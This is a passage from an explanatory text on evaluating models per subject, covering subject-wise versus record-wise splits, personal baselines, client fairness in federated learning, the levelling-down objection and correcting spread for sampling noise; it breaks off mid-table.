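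Two years later, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a way to measure how much of a record-wise score comes from recognising people. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that each person's records still shared a label but the label was unrelated to the disease. They then trained and tested a model on these labels with a record-wise split. Any performance above chance had to come from recognising people.

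They applied this to voice recordings that 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's, had made on their phones. With shuffled diagnoses, the typical AUROC was about 0.95. The AUROC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the model had apparently learned little or nothing about the disease. With data from a finger-tapping task, the real diagnoses did better than nearly all the shuffled ones, which means the model had learned something about the disease as well. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of the underfitting that Little describes, but not enough to explain the difference between the splits. They recommend recruiting more people to reduce underfitting.

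### Shortcuts and real differences in EEG

The two explanations, that models recognise people and that people differ, are easy to confuse because both predict a lower score on new people. *What Causes Performance Degradation in Cross-Subject EEG Classification?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them using recordings with two sets of labels. Fifty people, 25 of them with Parkinson's, listened to a series of sounds. One task was to tell from a short stretch of EEG whether the sound was standard or deviant, a label that varies within each person. The other was to tell whether the listener had Parkinson's, a label that is fixed for each person. Wang and colleagues used the same network for both tasks and repeated the tests with shuffled labels.

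| Task | F1, same people in training and test | F1, new people in test |
|---|---|---|
| Type of sound | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Type of sound, labels shuffled | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 98.4 | 67.7 |
| Parkinson's or healthy, diagnoses shuffled between people | 98.2 | 49.6 |

Guessing would score about 50. When the same people were in both the training and test sets, the network did as well on random diagnoses as on real ones, so its score of 98.4 isn't evidence that it could detect Parkinson's. It could also identify which of the 50 people a recording came from, with an F1 of 98.6. Relying on identity is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that happens to predict the label in its training data but not elsewhere.

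Wang and colleagues infer that differences between people reduce performance only slightly and that the shortcut accounts for most of the 31-point drop. The shuffled labels are strong evidence that the shortcut exists, but the comparison between the tasks is weaker evidence of its size, because the effects of Parkinson's on the brain may vary more from person to person than the response to an odd sound does. The 67.7 is also uncertain, because its standard deviation over five repetitions was 9 points and each test set had only about ten people.

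Still, it is better than chance. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, a survey of methods for new users, likewise note that models rarely depend on the shortcut alone. They add that differences between people can hurt performance even when identity doesn't reveal the label, as in recognising emotions, where a person's label changes. The smartphone data above are a clear example.

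*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, a comparison of more than 100,000 trained models, found the same pattern in other recordings. With record-wise splits, three of the four networks came close to 100% accuracy, both in detecting Parkinson's and in distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease, people with another dementia and healthy people. With subject-wise splits, the best network's median accuracy was 85.4% on the Parkinson's task and 58.1% on the dementia task. The choice of split mattered much less for decoding hand movements, which every participant both performed and imagined.

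The study also found a flaw in how leave-one-subject-out testing is often done. Developers usually stop training a neural network when its error on some held-out data stops improving. If those data come from the one test person, training stops at the point that gives the best result for that person. Tested this way, a network called DeepConvNet had a median accuracy of 100% on the Parkinson's task. When data from groups of about eight people were used both to stop training and to test the network, its median was 53.3%, hardly better than guessing. These medians are not strictly comparable, since one is over people and the other over groups, but the difference is large. Nested testing solves the problem by using data from a separate set of people to determine when to stop training. On the two disease tasks, accuracy was higher with nested testing than without it for fewer than one person in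 ten.

Varoquaux had given another reason not to leave out one case at a time: tiny test sets measure error poorly. Varoquaux recommended testing on 10% to 20% of the data.

*Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data* (Abtahi, 2026), a study of sports injuries, shows which models gain most from a record-wise split. It used 623 hops by 72 people recovering from knee surgery to predict whether they feared another injury. Each person had a single label.

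| Model | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, leaving one person out |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Nearest neighbours is well suited to recognising people because it classifies a record by looking up the most similar ones. Large collections of decision trees are also well suited to it. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so it can memorise little about any one person. A record-wise comparison would therefore have favoured the models that memorise, putting them 21 points ahead of logistic regression instead of 5 or less. The accuracies on new people may still be slightly too high. Abtahi ranked the features on pooled data before the tests began and argues that fixing them in advance avoids bias, but the ranking could have used the labels of people who were later treated as new in the tests.

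### Personal baselines and user lift

Testing on new people is the wrong way to evaluate an app that follows the same user for months and estimates, say, their daily stress, because the app can learn from that user's past data. However, it might learn only the user's usual level, which the user already knows.

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, therefore compare a model with two simple guesses. The population baseline is the error from giving everyone the same constant guess, the usual value for the whole group. The personal baseline is the error from always guessing a subject's own usual value. "Usual" means the average for a level of stress and the most frequent answer for a yes-or-no question. For user i, with personal baseline Bᵢ and model error Eᵢ,

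user liftᵢ = Bᵢ − Eᵢ

A positive lift means the model beats the guess. DeMasi and colleagues want researchers to report how lift varies across users and test whether its mean is above zero.

Suppose two people rate their mood from 1 to 10 for four days. They live in different places, so a model with access to their phones' locations can easily tell them apart.

| Person | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Model's prediction each day |
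|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Over all eight days, the model's root mean squared error (a typical size of miss that gives large misses extra weight) is 1 point, the same as guessing 8 for Ana and 2 for Ben every day. User lift is zero for both, and the model can't predict whether today will be better than yesterday for either of them. It looks better against the population baseline of guessing 5 for everyone, which has an error of 3.16 points, so the model seems to remove two-thirds of the error. The correlation between prediction and mood is also high, at 0.95.

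The high correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two people. In general, guessing each person's average explains this share of the variance in mood:

V_between / (V_between + V_within)

V_between is the variance of people's average moods, and V_within is the variance of one person's mood around their own average. For Ana and Ben, V_between makes up 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, of the total variance. DeMasi and colleagues report that personal averages can explain over 80% of the variance in some real mood measures, which means V_between is more than four times V_within.

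They then tested models on two well-known phone datasets. StudentLife followed students at an American university through a term, and 15 of them had enough data. Friends and Family covered people connected with another university, of whom 31 qualified. Everyone included had at least 30 days of ratings. From each day's locations, the team computed features such as time at home, distance moved and how routine the day was, and used these to predict stress or happiness. The results below are for models each trained on a single person's data, which did better than models trained on everyone's data.

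| Prediction | Personal baseline | Model error | Mean user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, level of stress | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Friends and Family, level of happiness | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
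| Friends and Family, level of stress | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

No mean lift was significantly above zero, although the models were much better than the population baseline. The small negative lifts for levels probably come from how the personal baseline was computed, rather than from any harm done by the models. DeMasi and colleagues computed each person's average from all the days, including the one to be predicted, but the models were trained without that day. A model that learned only the average of the other days would have an error n / (n − 1) times that of the personal baseline, where n is the number of days. With 30 days, baseline errors of 0.75 and 0.81 become 0.78 and 0.84, which is about what the models achieved, so they seem to have learned only the person's average.

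DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed similar studies of mood and stress. About 77% of the studies reported no personal baseline. The team describes those studies as using the population baseline, but only about half of all the studies reported a population baseline.

User lift depends on how error is measured, and plain error rates give little credit for spotting rare events. If someone is unhappy one day in six, always guessing "happy" is wrong only 17% of the time, but it never catches a bad day. A model that caught most of the bad days but raised some false alarms could have negative lift and still be useful. For such uses, evaluators should compute lift with a measure that counts a missed bad day more heavily than a false alarm.

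Newer studies have made the simple guess more realistic by using only information available at the time. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (2024) tested several guesses on seven mobile-health datasets. The best guess was the user's last answer in four datasets and the average of the user's past answers in the other three. These guesses sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models.

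*Longitudinal DLQI trajectory patterns and early risk updating in telepharmacy-monitored psoriasis* (2026) applies the same idea to skin disease. Its models predict whether a patient's score on the Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI), which measures how much skin disease impairs quality of life, will fall by at least 4 points in six months. Patients who start below 4 cannot improve that much, so the study includes a rule that predicts improvement for everyone who starts at 4 or above. The main reference model uses only the starting score, and the more complex models have to improve on it.

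### People in the training data and people outside it

A service with many users includes both people whose data trained the model and people who join later. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, measure performance for the two groups separately. In federated learning, each device or institution is called a client, and many clients never take part in training. Yuan and colleagues set aside about 20% of the clients entirely, then hold back some of each remaining client's data and train on the rest.

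This gives three scores. The out-of-sample gap is the drop in score from the training data to new data from the same clients. The participation gap is the further drop from that new data to data from new clients. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Participating clients, training data | Participating clients, new data | New clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
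| Handwritten digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Photos, 10 classes | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| Photos, 100 classes | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| Next word on Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 |

The participation gap is between 0.3 and 3 points, much smaller than the drops in EEG diagnosis. In most of these tasks a client has examples of many labels, so recognizing the client does little to help a model predict the label. The gap also appeared when the researchers trained on pooled data, so it is not a side effect of federated learning. The photo results are less informative about real users because the researchers created those clients by grouping similar images.

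Averages hide part of the difference here too. For handwritten digits, the participation gap averages only 0.7 points, but at the 5th percentile, participating clients scored 100% and new clients 91.7%. But for a writer with only a dozen test digits, 91.7% would be a single mistake. Yuan and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution over clients for both groups.

They also varied how many people supplied the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. At one extreme, 5% of the writers supplied 128 digits each, and at the other, 80% supplied 8 each. Accuracy was higher with more writers, both for participants and for newcomers. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually recruit more people before collecting more data from each. Recruiting more people is also the remedy for underfitting in medical studies.

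### Which test fits which use

| Question | Split | Simple guess to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Can it diagnose someone new? | Subject-wise, with separate people for tuning | The commonest diagnosis, or a prediction from age and sex |
| Can it follow a current user from now on? | By time: train on earlier records, test on later ones | The user's past average or last value |
| Will it suit a new user after a short set-up? | Subject-wise, then adapt on the new user's first records and test on the rest | The user's average during set-up |
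| Will it work at another hospital? | By hospital | The commonest diagnosis at the new hospital |
| How much do users gain by contributing data? | The three-way split of Yuan and colleagues | The same guess for contributors and newcomers |

A personal baseline doesn't apply to diagnosing someone new, because the person has no past diagnoses to guess from. If a condition never changes, the baseline would always be right, but it would be useless because it would require the diagnosis in advance.

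A random record-wise split is suitable for one limited task, filling in missing records for people already in the dataset. For example, a researcher estimating the mood ratings that participants skipped during a finished study can use records from before and after each missing day. The estimates should still be more accurate than each participant's own average.

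## Measures of spread and of the worst-served subjects

A well-designed test gives one score per subject. When there are many subjects, the evaluator has to summarize their scores in a few numbers. Some common summaries measure how far apart the scores are, and others measure how low the worst scores are.

### Seven measures and how to fool them

In the ten-user example, Model A gives two users 95% accuracy, six users 90% and two users 40%, while Model B gives everyone 80%. Suppose a third model, Model C, gives everyone 50%. In the formulas, m is the number of users, sᵢ is the score of user i and S is the subject average.

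| Measure | Formula | Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √( Σ(sᵢ − S)² / m ) | How far from the average is a typical user? | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | 75th percentile − 25th percentile | How wide is the middle half of users? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th-percentile score | Highest score that nine users in ten reach | What can nearly everyone count on? | 40% | 80% | 50% |
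| Minimum | Lowest sᵢ | How does the worst-served user fare? | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Mean of the worst 20% | Mean of the lowest 0.2m scores | How do badly served users fare on average? | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Share below 70% | Number of users with sᵢ < 70%, divided by m | How many people get inadequate service? | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Generalized entropy index | Σ( (sᵢ/S)² − 1 ) / 2m | How large are the differences relative to the average? | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |

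Model C is wrong half the time for everyone, yet it has a perfect result on all three measures of spread. It also scores higher than Model A on the minimum, the 10th percentile and the worst 20%, although eight users in ten would be far better off with A. Of the seven measures, only the share below 70% ranks A ahead of C.

The standard deviation also counts scores above the mean in the same way as scores below it. If Model A's two best-served users went from 95% to 100%, its standard deviation would rise from 20.6 to 21.4, though nobody would be worse off. The interquartile range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so for Model A it would be zero even if the two worst-served users got nothing right.

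The 10th-percentile score leaves out the lowest tenth of scores. If one user scored 0% and the other nine scored 90%, the 10th percentile would be 90%. Software that interpolates between neighbouring scores would give 81%, so evaluators with few subjects should state which method they used. The minimum does include the user at 0%, but it depends on one person's records, so it is very sensitive to sampling noise. Adding people can also lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model tested on 5,000 users will tend to look worse than the same model tested on 50.

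The mean of the worst 20% is steadier, but it is also an average, so two users at 40% count the same as one at 0% and one at 80%. The share below a threshold does not measure how far below it people are. Model A's share would stay at 20% if its two worst-served users fell from 40% to 0%. If those two users were instead at 69%, raising them to 70% would cut the share to 0%.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, took the last measure in the table from economics, where researchers use such indices to study incomes. For any α other than 0 or 1, the general formula is

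E(α) = Σ [ (sᵢ/S)^α − 1 ] / ( mα(α − 1) )

With α = 2, the index is half the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. For Model A that gives ½ × (20.6 / 81)², or 0.032. The index is zero when everyone has the same score, and it falls when a better-served person loses a little and a worse-served person gains the same amount. Speicher and colleagues applied it to the benefit each person gets from a decision, for example 0 for a deserving applicant whom the system refuses, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for an undeserved approval.

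The index is the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. In the earlier grouping where one half of Model A's users averaged 70% and the other half 92%, the part between groups is 0.009, or 29% of the total. In the grouping where both halves averaged 81%, it is zero. Speicher and colleagues found that methods for closing gaps between groups may address only a small fraction of the total inequality. They can also raise the total by increasing the differences within groups.

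The index also has a weakness. Because it is relative to the mean, halving everyone's accuracy leaves it unchanged, and its value depends on whether the evaluator counts right or wrong answers. For example, a model that is 65% accurate for half its users and 35% accurate for the other half has an index of 0.045 by either accuracy or error rate. Model A's index is 0.032 by accuracy but 0.587 by error rate, so A is more equal than the other model by accuracy and much less equal by error rate. Each model's standard deviation is the same for accuracy and error rate.

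### Fairness between clients in federated learning

In federated learning, where each client keeps its own data, researchers often publish several of these measures side by side. An influential early example is Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. Training normally minimises a weighted sum of losses, where a client's loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions for that client get worse:

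f(w) = Σ pₖFₖ(w)

Here w stands for the model's adjustable numbers, Fₖ is the loss of client k, and pₖ is usually that client's share of all records. Clients with more data therefore count for more, as in a pooled average. Li and colleagues proposed q-FFL, which raises each loss to a power:

f_q(w) = Σ pₖFₖ(w)^(q+1) / (q + 1)

At each step of training, this objective multiplies a client's weight by Fₖ^q. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 0.8 gets four times the weight of an equally large client with a loss of 0.2, and with q = 5 it gets 1,024 times the weight. Setting q = 0 restores the usual objective. As q grows very large, only the client with the highest loss matters, which was the aim of an earlier method by Mohri, Sivek and Suresh.

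Li and colleagues defined fairness as uniform accuracy across devices and measured it mainly by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. They also reported the mean accuracy of the worst 10% of devices and of the best 10%. Each cell below gives the result with q = 0, then with q above zero.

| Dataset | Pooled average, % | Worst 10%, % | Best 10%, % | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
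| Vehicle sensors | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Tweets | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |
| Synthetic data | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |

For the vehicle sensors, the standard deviation fell from about 17 points to 7 with almost no loss in performance. The headline figure, a 45% average cut in variance, was raised largely by that dataset, where the cut was 84%. In the other three it was between 27% and 35%. The best-10% column is useful because it shows whether scores became more uniform because the clients who had been doing well got worse.

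Later researchers looked for the cause of uneven accuracy in how the server combines updates. Each client proposes a change to the shared model, and a change that helps one client can hurt another. In *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021) attributed the unevenness to conflicting updates of very different sizes, because the largest dominates the average. Their method removes the conflicting part of each update before averaging.

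In *CRAFT*, Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026) instead choose the combined update closest to the previous round's that still points in a helpful direction for every participating client. They compared 14 methods. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10, a set of photos they divided very unevenly among 1,000 simulated clients. FedAvg is the standard method of averaging updates, and q-FedAvg is the algorithm Li and colleagues designed for q-FFL.

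| Method | Mean | Best 10% | Worst 10% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.6% | 72.7% | 1.5% | 19.5 |
| q-FedAvg | 35.2% | 71.6% | 1.9% | 19.1 |
| FedMGDA+ | 23.5% | 61.2% | 0.0% | 19.3 |
| ConFIG | 52.5% | 87.2% | 14.6% | 21.1 |
| CRAFT | 80.6% | 100.0% | 47.9% | 15.9 |

CRAFT is ahead on every measure. FedMGDA+ has a smaller standard deviation than ConFIG, but its accuracy is lower for the best-served clients, on average, and for the worst-served tenth of clients, where it is zero. *CRAFT* therefore compares standard deviations only between methods with similar means. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, CRAFT's worst-10% accuracy was 47.4%, against 30.5% for FedAvg and 29.8% for q-FedAvg, so the earlier gains from q-FFL did not carry over to this test.

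Some studies reduce client fairness to one percentage. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Elbamby and colleagues, 2025) reports a relative improvement of 37%. A reader can't tell from that figure alone whether badly served clients gained or well-served ones lost.

Naseer and Shoaib (2026), in *When More Parameters Hurt*, focus on the gap in performance between the average client and the worst one. They divided 120,000 news stories among ten simulated clients and trained two models, TextCNN and DistilBERT, to sort them by topic. TextCNN is a small network with 2.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). DistilBERT has 66 million and had already been trained on books and Wikipedia.

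| Division of topics among clients | TextCNN: average, worst, gap | DistilBERT: average, worst, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely uneven | 86.6, 54.5, 32.2 | 80.8, 30.7, 50.1 |
| Moderately uneven | 95.6, 91.9, 3.7 | 93.6, 92.3, 1.3 |
| Nearly even | 97.8, 94.7, 3.1 | 91.3, 91.3, 0.0 |

In the extreme case, where one client had 118 stories and another had 34,742, the larger model widened the gap from 32 to 50 points. When the stories were divided less unevenly, it narrowed the gap. But a smaller gap can accompany worse performance for everyone. In the bottom row, DistilBERT's gap is zero, so a developer who chose by the gap would pick it, even though every client does worse with it than the worst-served client does with TextCNN.

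The evidence that larger models hurt the worst client is weak. Naseer and Shoaib used a single random seed, so another division of the same stories might give a different result. On a set of tweets, the larger model had the smaller gap even in the extreme case (43.1 points against 63.2). DistilBERT's worst-client accuracy on the news stories varied between 15% and 32% during much of training, so the gap depends on when training stops. The paper gives TextCNN's worst-client accuracy as 54.5% in some places and about 32% in others. If the lower figure were right, the two models would have almost the same worst-client accuracy.

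The zero gaps may result from how the clients were scored. Naseer and Shoaib tested each client on all the test stories about topics in its training data. Clients with all four topics therefore have the same test set, so a single shared model must get the same score for each of them. This makes TextCNN's gap in the bottom row hard to explain.

### The levelling-down objection

If fairness means equal scores, a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the people it serves well. Lowering the scores of eight of Model A's users to 40% would bring every measure of spread to zero without improving anyone's score.

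The philosopher Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, raised an objection to the belief that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, any event that removes inequality must be an improvement in one way, even a misfortune that brings the better off down to everyone else's level and helps no one. Many people find this conclusion absurd.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods level down. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can first move some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when further false alarms would be unacceptable, they can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The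 system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping Black patients.

Software tends towards this solution because an equality rule fixes only the difference between two rates, not how high they are. A program that searches for the most accurate model satisfying the rule will change the least certain predictions, because changing those reduces accuracy least. It therefore raises the rate in one group and lowers it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed gaps by lowering the average detection rate for every group.

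A loss for the well served is not levelling down if it makes a gain possible elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested q-FFL on photos of three kinds of clothing. Accuracy on shirts, the worst class, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%, while pullovers fell from 84.5% to 78.9% and T-shirts from 85.9% to 80.4%. People can disagree about whether that trade is worth making. With a higher q, accuracy fell another 1.0 point on pullovers and 1.7 on T-shirts. It rose only 0.5 on shirts, which is within the variation between training runs, so this second step is close to levelling down.

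Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of their values. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 150, half at 199 and half at 200, and half at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cares only about equality must prefer the first. Someone who also cares about total welfare can prefer the second to the first, and the first to the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) points out that this reply does not fully remove the objection, because such a person must still call levelling down better in one respect.

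Some egalitarians accept that consequence. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians need not give up or seriously revise their view in response to the objection. The objection depends largely on the idea that an outcome can't be better in any way unless it is better for someone, and egalitarians can reject that idea.

Others defend equality for its effects. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that levelling down may be justified where one group's advantage comes at another's expense, as in competition for jobs. It can also be a useful protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's exclusion of same-sex couples was in dispute. But when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, it treated everyone alike and still expressed contempt for Black residents.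 The argument from competition has little force in cancer screening, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another.

In Parfit's alternative, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but equality is not good in itself. Making someone worse off for nobody's benefit is therefore never an improvement in any respect. The q-FFL objective has this structure, although Li and colleagues describe its purpose as uniformity. Raising one client's loss while the others stay the same always makes the objective worse.

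Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting minimum rates instead of requiring equal ones. In the screening example, developers would set a minimum acceptable detection rate for every group, then look for the most accurate model that meets it. They would still compare groups to find problems, but would publish each group's rate as well as the difference, so readers could see who gained and who lost.

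### The values behind a choice of measure

Choosing between models by a single summary means deciding how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The table applies five rules to Models A, B and C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 81% | 80% | 50% | A |
| Best worst case | 40% | 80% | 50% | B |
| Fewest users below 70% | 20% | 0% | 100% | B |
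| Fewest users below 85% | 20% | 100% | 100% | A |
| Highest sum of square roots of scores | 89.1 | 89.4 | 70.7 | B |

The mean corresponds to utilitarianism, which counts a point of benefit equally whoever receives it. The mean rises even if one user loses 40 points, as long as nine others gain 5 each. Using it to measure benefit also means assuming that benefit rises linearly with accuracy, which is not true of a speller.

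Judging a model by its worst case gives the worst-off person absolute priority. With ten users, raising one user's score from 40% to 41% would justify lowering the other nine from 90% to 41%. Few people would accept that for a music app, though something like it may be reasonable for a safety device where any weak point could kill someone.

A threshold rests on the idea that it matters most that everyone has enough. Whoever uses one has to say how much is enough, and moving the threshold from 70% to 85% reverses the choice between A and B. Philosophers who give priority to everyone having enough usually also care how far below the threshold people are, which a simple count of users doesn't measure.

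The last rule in the table is one version of the priority view. Square roots grow more slowly as scores rise, so the rule gives more weight to a one-point gain for a user at 40% than for one at 90%. Other functions would give the worst off more or less priority, and the data can't show which function is right.

All these theories concern how well people's whole lives go, and accuracy is at most a small part of that. The user a speech recogniser serves worst may be rich and healthy. An evaluator who gives priority to low scores is therefore making a judgement about the service, and needs a separate argument to show that this priority helps disadvantaged people.

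### Plots of every subject

With a few dozen subjects, evaluators can plot every score in a sorted dot plot, with one dot per subject, ordered from lowest to highest. Model A's plot would have two dots at 40%, then a jump to six at 90% and two at 95%. None of the summaries in the first table show that jump. Each dot should have an error bar to show the sampling noise.

For thousands of subjects, a cumulative curve is clearer. Its height at score t is the share of subjects who score t or less. Model A's curve stays at zero up to 40%, jumps to 20%, stays flat until 90%, jumps to 80% and reaches 100% at a score of 95%. A reader can find the 10th percentile where the curve first reaches a height of 10%, and the share of users who miss a 70% threshold from its height just below that score. The area under the curve is the mean error, which for Model A is

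0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 19 points

and 100 − 19 gives the subject average of 81%. If one model's curve is never above another's, it is at least as good at every percentile, and the choice of measure hardly matters. The curves of A and B cross, so it does matter.

*CRAFT* uses histograms, which count the clients in each range of scores. Histograms are easy to read, but their shape depends on how wide the ranges are.

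None of these plots shows how a particular person's score changes when a developer replaces one model with another. If Model A′ had the same scores as A, except that the two users at 40% rose to 90% and two others fell from 90% to 40%, the sorted dots and cumulative curves would be identical, even though four people's scores had each changed by 50 points.

To see such changes, evaluators can plot each subject's difference between the two models,

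dᵢ = sᵢ(new) − sᵢ(old)

Two users score 15 points higher with Model A than with Model B, six score 10 points higher and two score 40 points lower, so the mean difference is only 1 point. A plot of the sorted differences with a line at zero makes it easy to see that eight users gain a little and two lose a lot.

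## Telling real differences from sampling noise

Scores would vary between subjects even if a model worked equally well for everyone. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting any record right, for every subject, and each subject supplies 75 records. By chance, it might get 57 right for one subject and 48 for another, or 76% and 64%. An evaluator needs to know how much spread chance alone would produce before interpreting such a difference.

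### Scores of identical subjects

If the model gets each record right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The score then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With 75 records and 70% accuracy, its standard deviation is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 75) = 0.053, or 5.3 points

The 10th-percentile score would be near 63%, although the true accuracy is 70% for everyone. The lowest score depends on how many people take part:

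| Identical subjects, 75 records each | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If an evaluator tested 1,000 such people and published only the lowest score, the model would seem to perform 17 points worse than average for that person.

### Subtracting the noise

Usually people do differ, and the measured spread combines real differences with luck. Write pᵢ for subject i's true accuracy and sᵢ for the measured score. Then sᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is luck. It averages zero whatever the subject's true accuracy, so it is uncorrelated with pᵢ, and the variances add:

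observed variance ≈ between-subject variance + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

Evaluators can estimate the last term by substituting each measured score for pᵢ, then subtract it. If the result is negative, they usually report zero. A subject with five right out of five needs care because the formula gives a noise of zero. Dividing by nᵢ − 1 instead of nᵢ corrects the estimate on average.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) derived the same equation for groups of people in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* and traced the correction to a 1954 statistics paper. In their simulations, noise also inflated the mean absolute deviation, the generalized entropy index and the gap between the best and worst scores. They based their correction on the variance because its bias has a simple formula.

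For Model A in the ten-user example, the observed variance is 471 squared points (dividing by nine, since the ten users are a sample). Subtracting the average noise term of 21 leaves 450. The true spread is the square root of that, about 21 points, so almost none of the measured spread is sampling noise.

### How much of the gap in Amazon reviews is real

The Amazon task in *WILDS* is a good test because it ranks models by the 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy, with 75 test reviews per reviewer. The 10th percentile was 53.8%, while the average was 71.9%. Koh and colleagues calculated that if all reviewers had the same true accuracy, the 10th percentile would be 65.4%.

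It is tempting to conclude that chance explains 6.5 of the 18.1 points and that the other 11.6 are real. This gives chance too much credit, because variances add and standard deviations do not. A rough estimate takes four steps:

1. On a bell curve, the 10th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so the measured standard deviation is about 18.1 / 1.28, or 14.1 points.
2. The sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 5.0 points.
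3. The true standard deviation is therefore √(14.1² − 5.0²), or about 13.2 points.
4. The 10th percentile of true accuracy is about 71.9 − 1.28 × 13.2, or 55%.

About 17 of the 18 points therefore reflect real differences rather than noise. The scores do not quite follow a bell curve, since they run from 12% to 100% with a longer lower tail, but a skewed curve with the same mean also gives about 55%. Luck could not have produced the reviewer at 12% either, because the lowest score among that many identical reviewers would be around 55%.

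The gap was nearly as wide for reviewers whose other reviews were in the training set, with an average of 74.7% and a 10th percentile of 57.3%, so it is not mainly due to the reviewers being new to the model. But a real difference between reviewers is not necessarily a fault in the model because, as Koh and colleagues point out, some people may write reviews that reveal little about the stars they gave.

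Noise matters more when comparing training methods on this task. With 75 reviews per reviewer, each review changes a reviewer's score by 1.3 points. For the reviewer at the 10th percentile, standard training reached 53.8%, and four alternatives reached between 52.0% and 53.3%. Three of those alternatives were designed to cope with differences between groups or domains. The difference between the highest and lowest of the five scores is less than one and a half reviews.

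### Mixed-effects models

Subtracting the noise gives a single figure for the spread. A mixed-effects model estimates the spread and the average together, and can also allow for differences between records, such as background noise in a recording. For right-or-wrong answers, a common form is

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = μ + rᵢ + θxᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that the model gets record j of subject i right, μ sets the general level, and xᵢⱼ describes the record. The subject's own deviation, rᵢ, is called a random effect because the method treats it as a draw from a bell curve with mean zero. Fitting the statistical model estimates the width of that curve, which is the between-subject spread on this scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a model of this type for AI agents, with random effects for tasks, benchmarks and other sources of variation instead of people.

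Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) showed in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* that leaving out the random effect can cause problems. They studied automatic speech recognition (ASR), which is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Because they counted errors, they used a Poisson model, but its random effect for each speaker works the same way.

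They simulated two groups of speakers with the same average error rate and 5,000 utterances per group. They then tested for a difference twice, once with a bootstrap that ignored who was speaking and once with the mixed-effects model. A sound method should find a "significant" difference about 5% of the time.

| Speakers per group | Spread between speakers (log scale) | False positives, speakers ignored | False positives, mixed-effects model |
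|---|---|---|---|
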